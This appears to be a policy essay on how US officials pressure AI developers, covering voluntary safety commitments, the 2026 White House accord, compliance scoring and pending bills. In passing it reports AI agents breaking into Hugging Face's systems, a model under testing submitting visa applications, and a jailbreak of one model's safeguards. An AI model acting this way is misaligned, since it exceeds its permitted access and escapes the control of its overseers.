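Developers who show officials an unreleased model usually do so under a written agreement. The Biden and Trump administrations both relied on such agreements, which no law requires a company to sign. The agreements therefore still result from informal pressure, or at least persuasion, but they give customers, critics and later governments a written text to hold the company to.

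### Why ask for promises

One advantage of voluntary agreements is speed. On September 29, 2026, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House, and by that evening he and the leaders of six companies had signed a safety accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was there, told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI and that consensus was "elusive". He has a point about proposals that describe particular systems. But he also helps decide what the House votes on, so he is partly responsible for its slowness.

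Trump argued from expertise, telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as seeing "tremendous self-policing" by companies that "understand that they have to self-police". He did not expect them to manage entirely alone, adding in *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that". The engineers who train a model do know more about it than anyone in Washington, which is a good reason to let them help design the tests but a much weaker reason to let their employer decide whether the model has passed.

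Officials can also correct a voluntary agreement quickly, whereas Congress would have to pass an amendment to correct a law. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe how the scope of the 2023 commitments changed within two months. The first seven signers promised to apply them to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. Read literally, this let a company that only matched GPT-4 ignore its promises. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signer's own best one.

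Companies also find it easier to be careful when their rivals are. A developer that delays a model alone may lose customers to competitors that don't, so each company has less to lose by complying if it expects the others to comply too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the lunch that developers were "moving together as one". A government is well placed to arrange such an agreement, but the agreement will last only if each company can see that the others are keeping it.

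Finally, an agreement can serve as the draft of a law. In the last paragraph of the September accord, the signers say it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. The 2023 signers said they would keep their commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. A company that has employed a safety auditor for a year would find it hard to tell Congress that models can't be audited. Promises can also outlast the government that asked for them. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments companies made that year, perhaps because they required no enforcement.

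On the companies' side, Altman called the talks with officials over GPT-5.6's release "very productive" after the model came out. On the day of the accord he told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model", so that it could make confident claims about safety. An executive who believes this has reason to welcome such talks, because officials' confidence makes his safety claims more credible.

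Supporters of voluntary agreements have different reasons for liking them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. But Trump promised the same day never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and he continues to oppose federal legislation. At San Francisco's Tech Week in October, founders and investors were delighted with the White House's position on regulating AI, which KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) sums up as "don't do it". The agreement appeals to them because it might replace a law, which makes it less likely to become law itself.

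### Three sets of terms

The first seven companies to sign the 2023 commitments, in July of that year, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises:

1. Test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, using both their own staff and outside experts.
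2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognize AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish what their models can and can't do.
7. Carry out research on risks to society.
8. Develop AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The list mixes precise duties with good intentions. An outsider can check whether a company pays people who find flaws. But the seventh promise also commits companies to "protecting children", which is so vague that a company could do almost anything, or nothing, and still claim to comply.

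The CAISI testing agreements are narrower than the 2023 commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024, as memoranda of understanding with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Their main advantage is that government researchers can examine the models directly instead of relying on the developers' descriptions. Under the 2023 commitments, companies mostly described their own conduct, if they described it at all.

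But testing has not settled arguments about what a model can do, because the public rarely sees the results. In the dispute over Fable, Anthropic and the Commerce Department each cited CAISI's work to support its position, and no outsider could check either side's claims.

The September accord, officially the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is shorter than either. It has under 400 words and four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment with the developer's intentions, and to ensure that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. Internal teams will oversee the controls, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether they work, and a committee of each company's board will review the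 reports.

Trump signed the accord with Anthropic's Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Huang, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. More than 30 people sat at the table, including Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, but neither of those companies signed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes him as calling it "almost like a constitution", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

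| | 2023 commitments | CAISI agreements | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Main promise | Eight, on safety, security and public trust | Government access to models before and after release | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee |
| Who checks | No designated body | Government testers | An auditor that the company hires |
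| Penalty for a breach | None | None, and CAISI cannot stop a release | None |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in all three columns. The accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments because it provides for ongoing checks by someone outside the company, but weaker than the CAISI agreements because the company chooses and pays that person.

### What has happened under the accord

Trump had promised to name people to watch over the accord, and on October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

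The task force's first action was to demand that AI companies report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products. It did so after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under testing had submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took charge of a working group on the accord, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary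 of defense, was to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the six companies again. Under the terms reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

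These steps come in an odd order. The auditor arrives a month before the company must have minimum standards, which it writes itself. The board committee may meet to review compliance on the day the standards are due, when it will have little to review. The companies also did not agree on a deadline for the auditors' work.

Some of this is excusable in a new arrangement, and an early auditor might help a company write better standards. Still, getting the signatures took one lunch, and agreeing on dates took another nine weeks. By early December the visible results were a task force, a demand for incident reports and a timetable. Promises are quick to obtain, but working out what they require takes about as long as it would under a law.

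### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

The best evidence on compliance concerns the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues broke the eight promises into 30 indicators taken from their text, such as whether a company used outside experts to attack its models before release. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published about itself by the end of 2024. A company got one point for each indicator its documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

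The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74% |
| Non-members | 41% |

The six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers suspect that the first signers already worked in ways that suited the commitments, so signing early probably did not make these companies more careful.

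Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. This promise matters because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The paper also gives an average of 23% for the same promise. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which gets zero in one place and full marks in another.

This is partly because the White House asked the same things of very different businesses. Some signers develop few or no models, so they have few weights to guard. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 44% on this promise, which is still poor for companies whose weights a foreign intelligence service would want. Meta scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%.

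The same problem inflates the best result. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them did not make models that produce either, so they met the promise only because they had nothing to mark. Leaving this promise out lowers the overall average from 53% to about 47%.

### What published documents can show

A low score means that a company did not show it had kept a promise, though it may still have kept it. Only the promise on public reporting committed companies to publish anything. A developer might have excellent defenses against spies, sensibly refuse to describe them, and score zero. The researchers acknowledge this, but they think most companies could disclose more without helping anyone steal their weights, because each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company and no company met them all.

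The scores can also be too high, because the scorers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did something else that worked against them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

A published policy also doesn't show that staff follow it. OpenAI had the highest score of the 16, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to company emails that Duball describes, citing a New York Times report, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months earlier. Executives had pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. A score based on documents from 2024 could not have predicted this, but the case shows that a company's conduct can differ widely from its disclosures.

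The commitments are also vague, which makes it hard to judge whether companies keep them. The two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, largely because the wording was ambiguous. A company can use that ambiguity to claim that it kept its word.

The scores are a fairly good measure of whether the public has any grounds for trusting a promise. The White House had named public trust as one of the three aims of the commitments. Yet 17 months after the first companies signed, seven of the 16 had not published enough to show that they had kept even half of their commitments.

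The study also cannot show how much of this behavior the commitments caused. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, but they would have done so anyway to sell the models. The accord's effects will be hard to isolate for the same reason. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, the day before it signed the accord. If it had halted the rollout a week later, Trump could have credited the accord with the decision.

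### Did the 1960s guideposts work?

Economists had a similar problem measuring the effect of the wage and price guideposts of the Kennedy and Johnson years, because they had to estimate how fast wages and prices would have risen without them. The guideposts were standards announced by the government rather than agreements signed by companies, but they relied on the same mixture of public promises and official disapproval.

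George Perry made the best-known attempt to estimate the guideposts' effect in *Wages and the Guideposts* (1967). He used an equation, based on earlier years, that linked pay raises in manufacturing to unemployment, consumer prices and profits. It predicted larger raises after 1962 than workers got. To use invented figures, if the equation predicted raises of 4% a year and workers got 3%, the missing percentage point would be the estimated effect of the guideposts, but it would also include the effect of anything else the equation left out.

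Perry therefore compared industries as well. If pressure from Washington was responsible, wage growth should have slowed most in conspicuous industries like steel, where a president would notice a large settlement. He found that it had. Other economists disputed this in the *American Economic Review* in 1969. The results of such equations are sensitive to the years and variables included, and wage growth in the conspicuous industries might have slowed anyway, because their unions had already won unusually large raises in the 1950s. The effect on prices is even harder to isolate, since a company that pays smaller raises can keep the difference as profit.

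Robert Solow, who worked for Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers when it drew up the guideposts, defended them, arguing that they probably had a modest effect. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, though they may have had no effect. The guideposts broke down in a tight labor market. In 1966 striking airline mechanics won raises of nearly 5% a year, when the guidepost was 3.2%, and by the following year the administration had stopped setting a figure.

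If the guideposts ever held, they did so only when restraint required little sacrifice. AI developers have not yet faced a test under the accord like the one the guideposts faced in 1966. Such a test would come when keeping a promise meant giving up a large lead or letting a rival launch first. A company's conduct then would be better evidence about the accord than anything it does by January.

### Too weak to matter

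Critics of the accord have focused on its lack of penalties. "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP. He considered the audit the accord's most powerful provision but said it would not stop incidents like the summer's hacks. Musk, who signed the accord, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers can reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

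The 2023 record supports much of this. Companies did well on promises that were cheap or good for sales, and badly on weight security, which is expensive and hard for outsiders to see. But the commitments had some value. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and they earned it by signing their testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor. Those two companies followed a vague promise with a specific one that gave officials real access, though nobody can show that the first led to the second.

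Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public verify the results. The accord does only moderately well by these standards. Its six signers have more in common than the 16 companies that made commitments in 2023, but Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, made the same promises as Anthropic. "Robust" controls could mean almost anything until the companies write their standards. The auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's board. If each company published even a summary, outsiders could compare the companies, and each signer would learn whether its rivals were keeping their promises.

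The more serious objection is that a weak agreement can make a strong law harder to pass. Trump and Johnson presented self-policing on the same day they played down legislation, and none of the bills that would make such terms binding had passed by December. But Congress had also failed to act before the accord existed, so the accord can hardly be the main obstacle. It would become the main obstacle if legislators began to cite the auditors as proof that the problem was solved.

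### Compulsory in practice

Libertarian critics, by contrast, complain that companies cannot really refuse. The best evidence against them is that some companies did not sign. Microsoft develops its own models and sells a great deal to the government, and its chief executive attended the lunch, yet there are no reports that officials have punished it for staying out. Its absence is hard to explain if the signatures were compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI may have felt less free after June, when officials had pressed both over releases before the voluntary framework of Executive Order 14409 existed.

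Companies may also have signed because the agreements required so little of them. Complying with a vague promise is such a small burden that even a faint chance of official displeasure outweighs it. The two objections are therefore compatible, since a government with a lot of leverage can easily get companies to sign a text that requires almost nothing.

The pressure is more visible after the signing. In October the task force's leaders told "all SI companies", meaning developers of what Trump calls super intelligence, that they would not accept late reports or inadequate fixes, and that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This warning applied to companies that had signed nothing as well as to the six signatories. The demand for prompt reports to the government also goes beyond the accord's four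 points, which deal with controls, auditors and boards. The leaders did not say what they would do to companies that failed to comply, or under what law.

The demand is reasonable. If a company's model interferes with a government website, the government should hear about it quickly, and most companies would find it hard to argue otherwise in public. But "will not be tolerated" is the language of an order, and the speakers included the head of an agency that can investigate any of these companies. An FTC official had already suggested in 2023 that breaking such commitments might count as a deceptive practice. It would be much easier to prove that a company had no auditor on January 1 than that it had failed to advance safety research, so the December timetable makes the accord both more useful to the public and more dangerous to the signers.

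A government could keep such an agreement voluntary by stating what a company risks if it declines, or if it signs and then withdraws. Officials have not done so for the accord. If one of the six companies misses the December deadline, officials could publish the fact and let customers and investors react. They could instead open an investigation or hold up a contract, which would confirm the suspicion critics have had since the lunch that the accord is not voluntary.

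## The case for replacing pressure with statute

If Congress had written the September accord's terms into a statute, each company would know what happens when it misses a deadline and who decides. Several people who disagree about how heavily to regulate AI want a law to replace informal pressure. They argue that officials pressure companies because Congress has given them no rules to apply, and that officials who are alarmed will act even without rules.

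### Improvising in a crisis

Mowshowitz made this argument in the spring, after the White House opposed wider access to Mythos. He wrote that opponents of regulation had for years treated even the first steps toward it as tyranny, so the government had nothing prepared when a dangerous model arrived and had to invent a response "in the heat of the moment". He also thinks lawmakers can only act too early or too late when a technology improves exponentially, because a rule is already overdue by the time everyone agrees it isn't premature.

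Earlier lawmakers might well have prepared for the wrong danger, but one abandoned rule was relevant to what happened in June. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to tell the government whether testers could jailbreak their models, meaning trick them into bypassing built-in safeguards. Trump scrapped the requirement. When Amazon reported that it had bypassed Fable's safeguards, officials and developers had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. A source told Axios that such a standard might have made the export controls unnecessary.

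Frazier and Rozenshtein drew a similar lesson from the collapse of the May order. They saw a choice between carefully considered, contestable rules now and regulation that is "indiscriminate and panicked later". They admitted that even the order's voluntary review had drawbacks. Developers that took part would launch later than those that didn't, and officials who helped choose a model's early users could favor some businesses over others. But they expected uncertainty to cause delays too, because a large company may put off using a new model if it can't tell whether the model is safe. They concluded that stability would have to come from Congress as long as a few phone calls could change the president's mind.

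The events of June support what they said about the panic but cast some doubt on the order they were defending. Trump had signed a shorter version of it ten days before the export controls, but it restrained nobody because the voluntary framework wasn't ready and officials didn't have to wait for it. A statute could have bound both the officials and the company.

### What the law should do

In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Dean Ball illustrates the difference by imagining an America with a large drug industry but no FDA, where officials boast that they don't license drugs. A company releases a promising cancer drug with many precautions, a few patients are hospitalized, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. The real FDA couldn't do this, because its statute lists the grounds for refusing a drug and, as Londoño also stresses, the agency has to give reasons and allow appeals.

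Ball follows the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in separating the questions that voters should settle from the technical work of carrying out their answers. Voters and their representatives would decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. Judging how serious a particular jailbreak is requires expertise, so Ball would leave it to competing private evaluators under public supervision rather than to an FDA for AI. White House officials had to judge the Fable bypass with little time or technical background, and they already disliked the company.

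The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, trusts this administration less than Ball does but would give the president more direct power. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It proposes a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

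Mowshowitz accepts review before release, but only for the largest models from the leading labs and under procedures that are hard to abuse. He would have CAISI run it. Helen Toner's proposed quarterly assessments would also cover models that a company never releases. A law that covered only releases could have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Supporters of a statute agree more on the need for a procedure than on what it should contain. Ball would keep politicians away from technical decisions, while the Center for American Progress would let a president make an emergency decision and have judges review it. Either approach would give a company written reasons and somewhere to take its complaint.

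### The Fable decision under two procedures

Anthropic drafted a confidential bill and showed it to members of Congress, and Politico published it in October. The bill is specific enough to compare with what happened in June. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives its thresholds for blocking a model, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the role of the courts. Anthropic has a stake in the law, so its draft shows what a statute friendly to developers would look like.

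| | Fable in June 2026 | Fable under Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported bypass, with no published threshold | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Evidence | Amazon's findings and intelligence that officials did not publish | Outside evaluations and a detailed case from the Commerce Department |
| Decision-maker | White House and Commerce officials | A federal judge, who need not defer to officials or evaluators |
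| Deadline | 90 minutes to withdraw, by Anthropic's account | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent risk after finishing an assessment |
| Appeal | A lawsuit after the product was offline | Commerce has to win in court before it can block the model |
| Public record | Letters that reporters obtained | Court filings, though a judge could seal secret evidence |

The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that the bypass made a billion-dollar cyberattack foreseeable and imminent. Because weaker models could find the same flaws, Commerce would probably have lost on the published evidence, and Fable would have stayed on sale. The suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos might have changed the result for that model, but a judge would have examined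 the evidence of that access.

The draft defines the size of the harm precisely but describes its probability only as "foreseeable" and "imminent". Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of damage this week, and taking it offline for the week would cost $200 million. The expected damage is $500 million, so the model should be taken offline. But a judge who takes "imminent" to mean "likely" would let it stay online, because the damage probably won't happen. These figures are invented, but the most serious risks from AI may well be like this one, improbable but very damaging.

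Hashim thinks the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. That worry is understandable after June, but it is a poor basis for a law that would govern every developer.

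The Center for American Progress favors a temporary power that would deal with much of this. Commerce could take a model offline for a few days if it gave its reasons in writing, but it would need a judge's approval to keep the model offline longer. If officials were wrong, the company would lose days of sales instead of the weeks that Anthropic lost.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

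Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the original FRONTIER Act, which reached the House in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks and tell the government about critical safety incidents under that version. Commerce would also license independent organizations to check the largest developers. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The bill is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

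Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Developers would at least know that they needed permission, whereas OpenAI could not have learned this from any law in June.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require limits on how fast a developer's models improve. The draft comes from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who is the only Republican behind any of the three bills.

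Amodei outlined his own plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Congress required that wait, officials would have less reason to phone one developer and ask for a delay, because the same delay would already apply to its rivals.

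### How much discretion would remain

A statute can replace a private request with an official decision and still leave the official free to decide as he likes.

| Proposal | What would take the place of a private request | Discretion left to officials |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluation and a power to block | Wide when blocking, because no binding standards define safety |
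| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Wide, unless strict criteria and deadlines govern approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government testing, standards and a power to block | Wide, especially before the standards exist |
| Anthropic's draft | A court order | Narrow |
| Amodei's November plan | A waiting period and a power to block training | Depends on how Congress defines risky training |

The MONITOR Act would give officials the most day-to-day leverage, because a developer couldn't launch a model until officials responded. Even without rejecting a model, they could hurt its developer by repeatedly asking for more tests.

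The SAFE AI Act's timetable is another problem, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. For part of that time, the Secretary could probably halt models before anyone had written the standards for judging them. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and the sponsors promise due process. That test is narrower than a general appeal to national security. But Lutnick would surely have argued that Fable met it, so developers' protection would depend on how quickly a court could rule against him.

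### Slow laws and fast models

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a day to say hello to another tree. Congress's record in 2026 fits the comparison. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate negotiators were working that month on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state laws, while the three December bills would all leave stronger state laws in place.

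Any bill that doesn't pass by early January dies with the current Congress, and its sponsors have to start again. If the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028. At the recent pace of six models in three months, developers would release about 36 more in those 18 months.

Bills also go out of date before anyone votes on them. By late August, a month after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language about containing models because of the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the July version covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a threshold dates quickly because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability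 from less computation.

Congress can avoid some of this by letting an agency update the technical details. Anthropic's draft wouldn't let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim calls this rigidity indefensible, given how fast Anthropic itself expects AI to advance. But an agency that can change the standards has more discretion, which developers fear after June. A reasonable compromise is to let the agency revise its tests after publishing them for comment, while Congress fixes the time limits and the appeals process, which doesn't need updating whenever someone releases a stronger model.

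A new statute won't help much if nobody can carry it out. CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million in July, according to Axios. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year for the work Trump's own AI plan had assigned to it. Without more testers, a licensing law would produce the long queues that Sacks predicts.

### Whether the companies would write the law

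According to Fortune, Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" is that Anthropic wants strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate startups and open-source competitors. Amodei replied in August that his company tries to disadvantage leading developers relative to smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending.

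The July FRONTIER Act has a similar design. Its annual audits apply only to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Few startups would reach the spending threshold. Rules like these could still burden a well-funded challenger, but they don't match Sacks's description of a law that only Anthropic could live with.

Anthropic's own draft raises the opposite worry, that an influential company will make the rules too easy on itself. Under the draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and evaluators could certify their own competence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Ball's idea of competing private evaluators has the same serious problem, unless a public body licenses them and punishes those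 who are too lenient.

Companies can influence informal decisions too, and with less scrutiny. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that large companies with access to the White House may gain more from shaping its discretion than from a comprehensive law. It also warns that making the present arrangement mandatory would lock in their advantage, so the law's contents matter as much as its existence. After Anthropic's draft leaked, critics attacked it within days, and the company promised to revise the part that would override state laws. But people outside the talks could not criticize the terms on which Lutnick lifted the export controls until he and Anthropic had settled them.

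### More to threaten with

A law that makes the government more likely to win in court also makes its threats stronger. If officials are 50% likely to act on a threat, and the law raises their chance of winning in court from 10% to 80%, the chance that they act and win rises from 5% to 40%. A company that would have refused before the law may then comply.

Officials can fairly use their power over a company to get something the law requires, but using it to get something else, such as a favor or a promise about an unrelated product, is dangerous. The risk depends on the kind of power. The July FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while Anthropic's revenue in August was running at about $65 billion a year, or $178 million a day. A threat to fine such a company would put much less pressure on it than a threat to stop its sales. Congress could therefore let officials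 fine companies for ordinary breaches and make it much harder for them to block a model.

Officials would also keep their current powers under an AI safety law. The export controls would remain in place unless Congress changed them, so a Commerce Secretary who disliked the new procedure could send another letter like the one of June 12. A new law could therefore give officials another power without limiting the ones they already have. Center for American Progress argues that disclosure and court review should apply to any restriction on a model "regardless of the authority used". Of the proposals for a statute, this one may do the most to reduce informal pressure, because it would cover the powers that officials used in 2026.

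### Pressure while a bill is pending

A pending bill gives officials no authority, and the danger they are worried about may arrive before it passes. When Anthropic announced Mythos, software companies needed weeks to repair their products, and no bill could have passed in that time. It was defensible for officials to ask Anthropic to wait for those repairs, but less so to ask it to wait because the government wanted the computing power.

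Such a request should state an end date and the reason for it, such as the time needed to repair a known flaw or finish a test. Neither OpenAI nor the White House announced when the limited release of GPT-5.6 would end. Officials could also base their requests on a published bill. If they asked every leading developer for the outside evaluation that the FRONTIER Act would require, each company could read the terms and see that its rivals faced the same ones. Companies would still be free to refuse, since Congress might reject the bill.

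Officials also have a better case for interim pressure if they are trying to pass a law. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, blames Congress for leaving technology companies to regulate themselves, and he has since introduced a bill. He could reasonably ask a developer to hold back a dangerous model for a month while he looked for votes. The Trump administration has a weaker case for such requests, because the president opposes federal legislation and has given no date for replacing the requests with rules.

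## Where the law divides persuasion from coercion

An official needs no statute to ask a developer to wait while Congress debates a bill, but does need legal authority to force it to. American courts have worked out the difference between asking and forcing almost entirely in cases about speech. The First Amendment stops the government from suppressing opinions it dislikes, and since 1963 the Supreme Court has held that officials can't avoid this limit by threatening private companies into suppressing those opinions for them. The plaintiffs who won these cases published novels, ran classified ads or campaigned for gun rights. A developer under pressure to delay a model has a much less certain claim to the same protection.

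### Paperbacks in Rhode Island

In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. Its members voted on which books and magazines were objectionable for readers under 18, and the commission sent notices to distributors. Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesaler that supplied paperbacks to most of the state, got at least 35 of them. The listed titles included the novel *Peyton Place* and issues of *Playboy*. The commission thanked Silverstein in advance for his cooperation, told him the police had the list, and in one notice added that cooperating would remove the need to recommend prosecution. A police officer usually came by soon afterwards to ask what he had done. Silverstein collected the unsold copies from shops and sent them back.

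Four publishers sued. The state argued that its commission could not punish anyone and only gave booksellers advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. Justice William Brennan rejected this argument in the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), writing that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. He was most troubled by the lack of procedure. A prosecutor would have had to prove in court that a book was obscene, while the commission could get it removed from shops without a hearing, an explanation or an appeal. Rhode Island's attorney general conceded that several of the listed publications were not obscene.

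Brennan allowed police and prosecutors to consult a distributor privately if they really wanted to help him obey a valid law. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented, would have given officials much more room. He thought that if the commission dropped its overbearing language, it could publish its opinions and ask for cooperation, because substantial companies with good lawyers could refuse and let a court decide.

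People could make Harlan's argument today about companies as rich as OpenAI. Brennan answered that a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court over them. That answer is weaker for an AI developer, whose newest model may be worth more than everything else it sells.

### A sheriff and two credit card companies

In June 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official stationery. He asked them to "cease and desist" from letting customers use their cards to buy ads on Backpage, a classified-ads site whose adult section he associated with sex trafficking. Dart had earlier sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. In the letter he cited the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name, within a week, someone he could work with. Both companies cut off Backpage almost at once. Two days after the letter, his office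 said in a press release that his demand "compels" them to do so.

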